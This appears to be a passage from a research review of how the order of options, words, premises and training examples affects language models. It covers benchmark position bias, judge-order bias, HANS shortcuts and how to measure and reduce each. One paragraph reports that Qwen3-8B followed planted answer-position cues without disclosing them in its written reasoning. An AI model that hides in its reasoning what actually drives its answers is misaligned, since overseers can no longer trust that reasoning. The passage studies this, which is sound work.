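Ko and colleagues also tried to train on the skewed questions without teaching the shortcut. They added a bonus to the model's score for every word in the first sentence during training, then removed it before testing. Because the bonus already accounts for where the answers are, the model gains less by learning their position. The size of the bonus mattered a great deal. With a bonus of 1 on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the weight of first-sentence words by about 2.7, BERT scored only 42.2 overall. When training could also adjust the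 bonus, it averaged 7.4, which multiplies the weight by more than 1,600, and the overall score rose to 81.6. The method works only if someone has already identified the cue and decided that it is worthless.

### Cues inside the prompt

Worked examples in a prompt can create a position cue without further training. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) tested this in *ABCD* with NonsenseQA, 1,000 questions made of random words. Each question has four options, also random words, and the researchers picked the "right" one at random, so knowledge cannot raise a model's score above 25%. The prompt included five worked examples, and the researchers moved the right answer to the same letter in all five and in the test question.

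Some of the 13 open models tested scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, referred to the examples' answers in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B consistently scored above 50% without mentioning them, so a reader of its reasoning would not learn where its answers came from.

The models' answers were not clearly mistakes, because when a question has no content, the examples are the only evidence available and following them is sensible. The result shows that models can detect the pattern, but not that they follow it when they could otherwise answer correctly.

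In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They put the right answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across the four positions. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, adding five worked examples to the prompt increased the gap from 15.3 to 56.9 percentage points. The gap also grew for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, from 1.6 to 10.1 points, but fell slightly for GPT-5.2, from 3.6 to 2.2. So worked examples can increase position bias on meaningful questions, though not in every model.

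Nowak and colleagues propose replacing the option letters with identical dashes and asking the model to write out its answer, which a separate program matches to the closest option. This method brought several models near chance on NonsenseQA. Across five real benchmarks, it cut the variance in accuracy between answer positions to about a third on average. It made almost no overall difference on MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options per question.

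### Accuracy can hide changed answers

One way to measure position bias is to move the right answer to each position in turn, as Li and colleagues did. *Hearing the Order* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for six models that answer questions about audio, and found that accuracy varied by up to 24% with the position of the right answer. Reordering the answers can also show whether a benchmark ranks models fairly. In MMAU, one of the benchmarks the paper used, the right answer is listed as A in 38.3% of questions and as D in 12.6%. Gemini-2.0-Flash beat Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the published version, 74.2% to 74.0%. When each model answered every question in all 24 possible orders and the researchers took the majority answer, Qwen won 78.0% to 75.7%.

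A cheaper test is to shuffle the options once and see whether accuracy changes. This can miss most of the effect. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in their original order and again after a shuffle:

| Original order | After the shuffle | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 6 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 16 |

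Accuracy is 70% in both orders, but 22 of the 100 answers changed, so the flip rate is 22%. The flip rate is always at least as large as the change in accuracy, and it can be much larger.

The extreme case is a model that always answers A. On four-option questions with a balanced answer key, its accuracy is 25% before and after any shuffle. Its flip rate is about 75%, because shuffling usually moves a different option to A.

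In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) shuffled the options in six medical benchmarks and found that the average accuracy of DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-7B changed by between 0.14 and 0.82 percentage points. They conclude that randomising answer positions doesn't meaningfully affect performance. That is fair for average accuracy, but they don't report how many answers flipped, which limits what we can conclude from the result. Qwen's accuracy also changed more on one benchmark, drawn from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, than the average suggests, going from 53.5% to 55.5%.

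Measuring the flip rate doesn't require an answer key. If a question has exactly one right answer, every flip means the model was wrong in at least one of the two orders. But models that pick their words partly at random will change some answers even when the order stays the same, so a flip rate means little without repeated runs in the same order for comparison.

*SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) removes the content instead, sending a model many meaningless prompts and counting how often it picks each answer position. This measures the model's preference separately from any particular set of questions. In a preliminary test, putting the correct answers only in positions that Claude 3 Haiku seldom chose lowered its MMLU accuracy from 67.0% to 53.3%. A preference measured on meaningless prompts is an imperfect guide to the model's preference on real ones, for the same reason as with NonsenseQA.

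### Order matters most when the model is unsure

To see when order changes a model's answer, it helps to know what the model would answer if the options had no order. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) estimate this by showing the model one option at a time and asking whether it is correct. They divide the probability of "yes" by the probability of "no" to get the odds for each option, then scale the odds to add up to 100%. If the probability of "yes" is 0.8 for one of two options and 0.5 for the other, the odds are 4 and 1, and the shares are 80% and 20%.

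They study "System One" models, which choose among listed options in a single pass without writing out any reasoning. A software agent might use one to pick a tool or decide which item on a screen to click. The order of the options then usually comes from the page layout or tool list, and anyone who controls that order can influence the choice.

The researchers used Qwen3-8B as a classifier by reading the probability it gave to each option's letter. They tested it on classifying bank customers' requests and varied the number of categories. Shuffling the options changed 4.7% of the answers when there were two options and 17.0% when there were twenty. On a second task, sorting newsgroup posts by topic, the share of answers that changed rose from 5.3% to 18.7%.

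The scores for options shown alone help to explain the rise. With twenty options, the flip rate depended on the share of the leading option:

| Share of the leading option when scored alone | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Below 80% | More than a third |
| 80% to 90% | 30% |
| 90% to 99.9% | About 17% |
| 99.9% or more | 7% |

The leading option had a share below 90% on 7% of questions when there were two options, and on 24% when there were twenty. More options make the model uncertain more often, and order has more influence when the model is uncertain.

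A developer who relied on the model's confidence when it sees the full list would mistake many fragile answers for firm ones. The average probability of its chosen letter ranged only from 93% on the least certain questions to 99.5% on the most certain.

We would expect something like this from the arithmetic of the 70% quiz. A fixed preference for one position can decide between two close options, but it can't make the model choose an option it has almost ruled out. In more than 90% of flips, at least one of the two answers was among the three that scored highest alone.

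A further experiment shows that a preference for certain positions does not fully explain the effect. The researchers left those top three options where they were, with the same letters, and shuffled only the other seventeen. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers. Shuffling only the top three among their own positions changed 14.0%, and shuffling everything changed 17.8%. So the order of options that the model almost never chooses can affect which of the likely ones it picks.

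### Taking order out of the answer

Cyclic averaging is a common remedy for position bias. For a question with three options, the model answers with them in the orders *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, and each option's score is its average log probability across the three orders. Because every option appears in each position once, a simple preference for the first position cancels out.

The result of cyclic averaging still depends on the starting order. Starting from *abc*, the method never uses *acb*, *cba* or *bac*, and *b* always comes right after *a* except where the list wraps around. With twenty options, it uses only 20 of about 2.4 quintillion possible orders. On the bank requests, Huang and colleagues measured a flip rate for cyclic averaging of 0.3% with two options and 10.3% with twenty.

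Their own method, Runoff, has two stages:

1. Score every option alone, and keep the leading ones until they hold at least 99% of the total, with a minimum of three.
2. Rank those candidates by score, and apply cyclic averaging to that ranking.

In both stages, the program sends the model the same requests whatever the original order of the options, so the answer can change only if the model responds differently to identical requests.

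Runoff also takes less compute than cyclic averaging for long lists. With 20 options, cyclic averaging requires the model to process 20 lists of 20, or 400 entries. Runoff with four candidates requires it to process 20 single options and four lists of four, or 36 entries. On the bank requests, Qwen3-8B took 77 milliseconds per question with Runoff and 308 with cyclic averaging.

The table shows accuracy, then flip rate, as percentages averaged over five benchmarks. Jev and Mercury Decide are commercial models built for this kind of decision.

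| Model | One list | Cyclic averaging | Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 / 22.8 | 66.8 / 11.6 | 65.8 / 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 73.0 / 14.4 | 73.8 / 7.1 | 72.2 / 0.0 |
| Jev 1.13 | 80.6 / 5.3 | 81.5 / 2.2 | 81.5 / 0.9 |
| Mercury Decide | 76.7 / 9.8 | 78.4 / 5.4 | 78.5 / 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 75.4 / 13.2 | 77.2 / 6.6 | 77.0 / 0.0 |

GPT-6 Luna gave the same answer whenever the researchers repeated a request, so its 13.2% comes from order, not noise. The figure ranged from 5.9% on the bank requests to 27.7% on MMLU-Pro. Jev and Mercury Decide sometimes returned different probabilities for identical requests, which explains the flips that remain under Runoff.

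Order invariance can reduce accuracy slightly. Runoff was less accurate than cyclic averaging on MMLU-Pro with all five models, by 3.1 points for Gemma, because the first stage sometimes drops the right answer on questions that need reasoning. For Gemma, it was also slightly less accurate on average than a single list. Seeing the options together helps a model choose, but it also allows their order to affect the choice. Scoring each option alone and taking the best is order-invariant too, but it averaged only 63.3% on the two open models, compared with 69.0% for the full method.

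In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off on questions with several right answers. The best of 27 models gave exactly the right set of answers on 41.8% of the benchmark's 1,604 questions. Some models tended to avoid particular letters even when those letters were correct. Asking about one option at a time reduced the unevenness between letters from 7.4 to 4.8 on the researchers' measure, averaged over three models, but also reduced the share of fully correct answers from 33.0% to 30.5%. Telling the models how many answers to choose lowered the unevenness to 3.5 and raised the share of fully correct answers to 54.0%. Some of the apparent avoidance of certain letters may therefore come from models stopping before they have chosen every correct answer.

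### Models as judges

Swapping the order of two responses directly tests whether a language model uses position as a cue when judging which is better, even if there is no answer key.

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) describes a simple way to separate a judge's view of quality from its preference for a position. The judge compares each pair of responses in both orders. Each verdict is scored +2 if the judge rates the first response much better, +1 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, and −1 or −2 if it rates the second response slightly or much better. Half the difference between the verdicts (first minus second) estimates the preference for the response that was originally first, and half their sum estimates the preference for the first position. If the judge gives +2, and then 0 after the swap, both estimates are 1, so the judge finds that response slightly better and being first adds about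 as much again. The method assumes that the steps on the scale are equal.

Judges differ in which position they favour and how strongly. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of text summaries where swapping the order affected the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases. It chose the second position both times in 794 of them and the first position both times in only one. GPT-4o-mini had 329 cases, with 273 for the second position and 27 for the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 cases and a much weaker lean, 68 to 38.

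*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a bias in the opposite direction for GPT-4o-mini. The response shown first won the majority of verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few questions, but the two results suggest that which position a model favours depends on the task or the wording of the prompt as well as the model. A correction based on measurements from one task may therefore worsen the bias on another.

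An overall figure can understate the effect of order. In the same study, GPT-4.1-mini looked fairly balanced, with the first response ahead on 17 of the 29 questions. But order had a statistically significant effect on 24 of the 29, favoring the first response on some and the second on others, so the effects largely cancelled out.

Order still affects the verdicts of more capable judges when two responses are close in quality. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most stable models changed about a quarter of their verdicts when the order of the responses was swapped. Because the responses were so similar, the rate would probably be lower for a good response against a bad one.

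Randomness doesn't fully explain these order effects. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), Gemini-3-pro compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. Repeated runs in the same order agreed 83–87% of the time, but swapping the videos changed the win rates greatly.

### Does written reasoning help?

Models that reason in writing before answering generally score higher on accuracy tests. Li and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt also reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst answer positions, from 15.3 to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. Accuracy was nearly equal across positions in DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode, which produces much longer reasoning.

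The improvement is less reliable outside English. With the same step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, while Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. These gaps are differences in accuracy, so a model with a small gap could still have a substantial flip rate.

Other studies, however, found that reasoning did not remove position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how strongly position affected the economic choices of four small models, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning made the effect larger in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and for Qwen3 8B it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the favoured position changed. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 remained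 susceptible to position bias as judges.

Position bias may also grow as a model's reasoning gets longer. NeuronFeed summarises a study of thirteen reasoning set-ups on multiple-choice benchmarks, in which twelve showed this pattern, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.41 after controlling for accuracy. The correlations alone are weak evidence, because hard questions tend to produce longer reasoning and also leave the model unsure, which is when order has the most influence. The researchers therefore cut reasoning off at different points and let the model continue. For one 7-billion-parameter model, continuations from late points moved to the favoured position 32% of the time, compared with 16% from early points. The summary doesn't define its bias score or describe these tests in detail, so the direction of the result is more informative than the numbers.

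These findings may be compatible. The same summary gives the full-size DeepSeek-R1 a bias score of 0.019 overall and 0.071 for the longest quarter of its reasoning. The model may answer most exam questions based on their content, which would keep the average bias small, while position decides its answer on a minority that it goes back and forth on. Economic choices and close comparisons between responses often have no clearly right answer, so position can have more influence.

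### Three causes that look alike

When a model's answers depend on the position of the options, it may have learned a shortcut from skewed training data, it may have memorised the test, or its architecture may process the options unequally. These causes have overlapping symptoms but need different remedies.

Ko and colleagues' experiment is good evidence of a learned shortcut because they changed only the training data. BERT failed on questions answered in later sentences when it was trained only on questions answered in the first sentence, but not when it was trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions. Such a shortcut also carries over to questions the model has never seen.

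Popular benchmarks are public, so a model may have seen their questions and answers in training. Memorised answers should not carry over to reordered options, so such a model would do best with the options in their published order. Nowak and colleagues found that many models were most accurate on MMLU-Pro in the original order, and that small changes of position caused substantial drops in accuracy. They attribute this to position bias, but memorisation would produce the same result.

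One way to distinguish a preference for certain letters from memory of the whole list would be to leave the right answer at its published letter and shuffle only the wrong options. Accuracy should fall consistently if the model has memorised the list, but not if it only prefers certain letters. Individual changes of answer wouldn't distinguish the two, given what Huang and colleagues found about shuffling unlikely options. A model that had memorised only the correct letter would also show no fall in accuracy, so questions written after the model's training would be a better comparison.

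The architectural explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model uses some words to interpret others. Most current language models have causal attention, which means the model's internal representation of each word can draw on earlier words but not on later ones.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, studied a consequence of this. They gave 21 such models four-option reading-comprehension questions, putting the passage either before the question and options or after them. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, which was about as low as with no passage.

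Ok and Lee tested two other explanations. If the models were unused to seeing the passage last, worked examples in that format should help, but five examples raised accuracy by only 3.1%. If the models had forgotten the options by the end of the passage, they should have trouble repeating them, but they repeated the options at least as well as when the passage came first.

The best evidence that causal attention explains the gap between the two orders comes from changing whether the options can attend to the passage. When the researchers put the passage first but blocked attention from the options to the passage, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. When they left the passage last but repeated the options after it, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 62.8%. Models with attention in both directions, such as BERT, showed almost no gap, but this is weaker evidence because those models also differ in size,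 age and training.

A learned shortcut and causal attention can each occur without the other. BERT has no causal attention, yet Ko and colleagues' training made it depend heavily on position. Prompts with the passage first are more common in instruction tuning, the extra training on following requests, but Ok and Lee found nearly the same gap between the two orders in models with and without it.

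Ok and Lee's result concerns the position of the passage, so it doesn't explain why a model favours A over D. But causal attention also treats the options unequally, because the model processes A without access to the later options and D with access to all the earlier ones. Shuffling the options in the training data stops the letter from predicting the answer, but the model would still have to learn to compensate for this inequality.

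## When does order carry information that a model should use?

The options in a multiple-choice question usually mean the same thing in any order, so a model loses nothing by ignoring their order. In many other kinds of text, order is part of the meaning or records something the words leave out, and a model that ignored it would get answers wrong.

### Sentences, stories, steps and rankings

"The doctor paid the actor" and "the actor paid the doctor" contain the same words, and only their order shows who received the money. Languages rely on word order to different degrees. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) lists English and Chinese as languages with strict word order, and Hungarian, Japanese and Latin as languages with freer order. In Latin, word endings mark the subject and the object, so *canis hominem mordet* and *hominem canis mordet* both mean that the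 dog bites the man.

Models seem to need word order even in languages where word endings also mark grammatical roles. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) reports that fully scrambling sentences brought the accuracy of two multilingual word-prediction models close to zero in every language tested, including Russian, which has rich case endings. But scrambled text is also unlike ordinary training data, so the drop doesn't measure the value of order alone.

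The order of clauses also carries information. Listeners take "they married and had a child" to mean that the marriage came first, although in formal logic swapping the two halves wouldn't change whether the sentence is true. The philosopher Paul Grice explained this kind of inference by maxims that people expect each other to follow in conversation, one of which is to be orderly. Speakers normally report events in the order they happened, so the order of the clauses is evidence about the order of the events. The timing isn't part of what "and" means, because a speaker can add "though not in that order" without contradiction.

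Changing the order of steps in a procedure can change the result. Doubling 10 and then subtracting 3 gives 17, while subtracting 3 first and then doubling gives 14.

Search results are a different case, because each result means the same thing wherever it appears. Their order reflects the search engine's estimate of relevance, which may draw on evidence that the results don't contain, such as how many other sites link to a page. If two results disagree, a model has some reason to trust the higher one. As with the 70% quiz, though, the value of the order depends on how it was produced. If a program sorted the results alphabetically, their position gives the model no reason to trust one over another, even if the list happens to look the same.

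### When ignoring order is the shortcut

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (guarantees that it is true), contradicts it or does neither. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were doing this with three crude rules:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This wrongly gets from "The doctor was paid by the actor" to "The doctor paid the actor".
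- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This wrongly gets from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This wrongly gets from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to "The artist slept".

The overlap rule ignores word order, and training on MNLI, a standard set of 392,702 pairs, reinforces it. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". These pairs are weaker evidence because a model can handle them by keeping the overlap rule and learning a separate rule about negation.

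HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, tests for the three rules. The rules give the right answer on half the pairs and the wrong answer on the rest. The vocabulary makes either noun plausible as the subject (doctors see lawyers and lawyers see doctors), so a model can't succeed by relying on which event is more common.

Four models trained on MNLI were almost always right on HANS pairs where the rules led to the correct answer, but their accuracy was below 10% in most cases where the rules led to the wrong one. Random guessing would score 50%. BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI, did better than the other models on the overlap pairs but still got 0% on those that swapped subject and object.

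The pairs are fairly hard for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 97% for three linguists. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the premise entailed the hypothesis (75%) or not (77%), so these rules don't seem to explain their mistakes.

BERT could probably tell a subject from an object, since it had done well on grammatical agreement tests that require this. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed its failure on HANS mostly to MNLI, whose examples rarely required that ability for inference. When they added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, about 8% as many as MNLI contains, BERT did very well on HANS and its MNLI score hardly changed.

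That fix was narrower than it looks. In a further test, the researchers withheld from training passive sentences that entail the hypothesis but kept similar ones that don't. BERT then scored 0% on the withheld kind, probably because it had learned that passives never entail the hypothesis. Another of the models, which has no access to word order, still failed on the pairs that require it, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

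Training on very little data didn't prevent the shortcut. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) turned the task into filling in a missing word and trained RoBERTa on only 16 MNLI pairs per label, or 48 in total. It scored 98.7% on HANS where the rules helped and 7.4% where they misled. By the counts above, a random sample of 48 pairs would usually contain no complete overlap, so the model must have learned the shortcut from something else, perhaps partial overlap or its earlier training on ordinary text.

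The problem also persists in older models trained in the usual way. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scores 84.6% on MNLI but averages only 9.5% on the misleading overlap pairs, with large differences between runs.

### Shuffling the words

Another way to check whether a model uses word order is to shuffle the words and see if its answer changes. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) did this with classifiers based on BERT, on many tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The classifiers kept between 75% and 90% of their correct predictions after the words were shuffled.

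In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 shuffled versions of each MNLI test pair, with no word in its original place. RoBERTa gave the right label to at least one shuffled version for 98.7% of the pairs, compared with an accuracy of 90.6% on the original pairs.

The increase from 90.6% to 98.7% shows that order affected RoBERTa's answers, though not in a way that has much to do with meaning. A model that ignored order would give all 100 versions the same label as the original, so its score would stay at 90.6%. The 98.7% isn't impressive in itself, because a model guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. Pham and colleagues' figure is better evidence that order often made no difference.

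A model's answers can also stay the same after shuffling because the test is easy. A film review containing "delightful" and "superb" is probably positive whatever the order of its words. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that many language tasks outside GLUE require word order. They also found that models trained on shuffled text retain some information about the original order, so shuffling the training data does not remove all order cues.

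Word order can matter little even in tasks meant to require a chain of reasoning. Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, gave LLaMA 2 and Flan-T5 science questions along with two facts that together implied the answer. Shuffling the words within each fact hardly affected accuracy. The models weren't obviously unscrambling the facts, because when asked to unscramble them, LLaMA 2 scored 10% and Flan-T5 21%. Removing words that the facts shared with the answer lowered accuracy much more, by 14 to 34 percentage points.

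But a reader can use a shuffled fact without recovering the original sentence. For example, the words "stopwatch", "measure" and "time" suggest only one sensible relationship. HANS is a stricter test of whether a model uses word order, because the words in its sentences allow several sensible relationships.

Newer models lose more when the words are shuffled, at least on harder questions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remains:

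R = 100 × (shuffled accuracy − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

With three labels, for example, a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% keeps (60 − 33.3) / (90 − 33.3), or 47%, of its advantage over chance. Four open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and OLMo 3 32B, kept 32–52% on MNLI after shuffling. They kept at most 27% on the three rounds of ANLI, a similar dataset whose writers tried to fool models. The four models answered without written reasoning.

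The gap between the datasets suggests that much of the performance models keep after shuffling comes from features of MNLI itself. To check whether the models had instead memorised MNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested them on 368 new pairs, some in MNLI's style and others without its best-known giveaway cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs. The test did not shuffle words, but it makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the general pattern.

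### Premises in the order of the proof

The order of premises doesn't change what follows from them, but Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) found in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that it made a large difference to how well the models of the time reasoned.

Their problems used invented words, as in "If fum, then wozz", so knowledge of the world didn't help. A model had to write out a proof in which every step was valid. The researchers arranged the rules in the order that the proof uses them, in reverse, and in several orders in between. They measured closeness to the proof order with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of rules in the same order as in the proof minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for the proof order, −1 for the reverse and about 0 for an unrelated order.

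With 12 rules, all of them needed, the models produced this percentage of correct proofs:

| Model | Proof order | Unrelated order | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 65.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The most common mistake was to invent a fact. Models tended to apply the rules in the order they appeared, and if the next rule needed a fact they hadn't yet proved, they sometimes asserted it.

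The researchers also made R-GSM, a set of 220 school mathematics problems, each in its original form and with its sentences rearranged. GPT-4-turbo scored 94.1% on the originals and 85.0% on the rearranged versions, and GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 67.3% to 51.8%. These drops are larger than a typical rearrangement would cause, because the researchers searched for orders that made a model fail and kept those that left the correct answer unchanged.

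They left out problems in which no other order preserved the answer, such as those that tell a series of events in causal order. But it isn't always clear which problems depend on order. In one that they kept, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills, which leaves him with 240 bills. The rearranged version mentions the lost bills last, and the model subtracted them at the end and answered 290. That is wrong, because the phrases "after getting home" and "while getting home" show when he lost the bills. But we'd expect a reader who assumes that events are told in order to make the same mistake.

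### Clauses and lines of reasoning

Tests from 2026 show that premise order still matters for newer reasoning models, although the natural order isn't always best. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) used 2-SAT problems in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*. Each problem is a list of conditions such as "either Ann is on the Blue team or Bob is on the Red team". The model must decide whether all of them can hold together and, if so, give an assignment that satisfies them.

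The researchers compared the order in which a program had generated the conditions with a random order. They tested four models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B, on four families of problems. Order had a statistically significant effect in every family.

In one family, where groups of variables are tied to each other's values, shuffling improved the results. The researchers suggest that placing related conditions side by side leads models to commit too early to a wrong idea of the structure. They based this explanation partly on reading the models' reasoning and didn't test it separately.

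Another family has two blocks of conditions joined by a single "bridge" condition, and moving the bridge made no significant difference. The researchers attribute this to models often restating the problem as an unordered set of constraints before trying to solve it. But shuffling the whole list did affect results in this family, so restating the problem evidently doesn't remove all the influence of order.

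The order of a model's own reasoning can matter surprisingly little once the reasoning is complete. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, a different group from the one behind the premise experiments, had models write out their reasoning, shuffled its lines, and made the same models answer immediately from the result. Accuracy, in percent, changed as follows:

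| Model | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | CodeElo (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 → 78.0 | 58.1 → 55.6 | 55.9 → 46.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 → 90.9 | 71.2 → 71.2 | 50.3 → 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 → 89.7 | 78.8 → 78.8 | 63.5 → 61.0 |

The paper's abstract says that shuffling lines lowers scores by less than half a percentage point. That is true for mathematics, but two of the three models dropped by about 7 and 10 points on programming. A likely reason is that the reasoning contains draft code, which depends on the order of its lines.

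In mathematics, the finished reasoning usually contains the answer, often several times, so the model may only have to find it. Hiding every occurrence of the answer lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%. Shuffling the lines as well lowered it only to 71.3%, so order still seemed to matter little, though the remaining text can leave the model almost nothing to work out. In one example from the paper, hiding the answer, 70, in the line "21+49 = 70" would still leave the sum to calculate. When the researchers also hid all the letters, shuffling had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 68.1% to 51.8%.

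The experiment therefore shows that a model can often find the answer in disordered reasoning, but not that it could have produced the reasoning in any order, which is closer to what the premise experiments test.

### Is a helpful order a cue or an aid?

A good order might make a problem easier to work through, or it might give away part of the answer. In the logic problems of Chen and colleagues, every conclusion was provable, so the order could not reveal whether to answer yes or no. But the model had to produce the proof, and listing the rules in the order the proof uses them gives away much of it. If there are no irrelevant rules, the model can apply each rule as it comes. Twelve rules can be arranged in about 479 million orders, so this order could convey up to 29 bits of information about the proof.

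Arranging the premises this way usually requires knowing the proof already, so a person with an unsolved problem often can't do it, though a textbook author may well. In that respect the order resembles the surgical ink in the skin-cancer photographs, which is informative but absent when a doctor most needs the classifier.

GPT-4-turbo didn't depend entirely on having the rules in proof order. It still proved 84% of the conclusions when the list was reversed, where a model that could only apply the next rule would fail. Proof order seems mostly to have helped GPT-4-turbo with work it could already do. The weaker models almost never succeeded without it.

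The direction of a model's errors can help to show whether order only makes the work easier or the model treats it as a cue. In the first case, a bad order should cause mistakes of all kinds, while in the second, the mistakes should lean towards whatever the order suggests. The witness puzzles in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) are a useful example. Alice says the train is late, Bob says Alice is lying, and further witnesses may accuse Bob or others. The model should believe a witness unless someone credible accuses them of lying. In the original order, the statement in question always comes first.

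The right answer was "yes, believe it" in only 9% of the 2,540 puzzles. Judging from the published scores, GPT-4o answered "yes" to about 56% of them in the original order and 29% after the researchers shuffled the statements. Steging and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o tends to assume the first statement it reads is true, which would make the order a misleading cue. Shuffling raised its score from 24 to 32, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

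By contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 49 to 32 after shuffling. In the original order, it accepted 79% of the statements that deserved belief, but after shuffling it accepted only 35%. The original order puts each accusation right after the testimony it attacks, unless the accusation starts a new chain, and this may have helped Claude keep track of who had accused whom. The same order can therefore mislead one model and help another, and an average across models could hide both effects.

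### The order of training examples

Engineers normally shuffle the training examples before every pass through the data (an epoch) because they assume the order is noise. Order still affects each update. Suppose a model has one weight that starts at 0. Example A moves it halfway towards 1, and example B moves it halfway towards −1. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.5 and then to −0.25, while training on B and then A takes it to −0.5 and then to 0.25.

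A training step on A changes the next gradient for B by roughly −ηHg, where η is the step size, g is the gradient for A, and H is the curvature (Hessian) of the loss on B. These changes can accumulate if the order stays the same, but they tend to cancel out if the data is reshuffled each epoch, because they then point in different directions from epoch to epoch.

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, tested this on addition modulo 9,973, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 9,973. A small two-layer network trained on 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. Four versions started from the same weights and used the same examples and settings. Only the order differed:

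| Order of the examples | Test accuracy | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after dividing by 99, same every epoch | 99.5% | 487 |
| One random shuffle, same every epoch | 99.5% | 659 |
| A new random shuffle every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the answer, same every epoch | 0.01% | 5,000 |

The network trained with fresh shuffles memorised its training examples but could not add new pairs. Sorting the examples by answer stopped the network from learning even the training examples, apparently because each batch covered only a few neighbouring answers and its updates conflicted with those from the next batch.

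Networks can solve this task by representing numbers with repeating waves, and the sorted order also affected the frequency of those waves. The network trained on the order based on 99 built its waves around a frequency of 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded to the nearest whole number. The same frequency appeared in all six runs with different starting weights and different samples of pairs. No single example contains that frequency, so the network must have got it from the order of the examples.

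This experiment is good evidence that order can determine what a network learns, and even whether it learns the task at all. It is weaker evidence that order is generally a useful source of information, because one of the two successful orders was an arbitrary shuffle. LeDoux explains that the shuffle worked because almost any fixed order of these numbers contains some repeating pattern, and the solution needs repeating patterns. The same may not be true of tasks such as recognising objects or answering questions, which the experiment didn't test.

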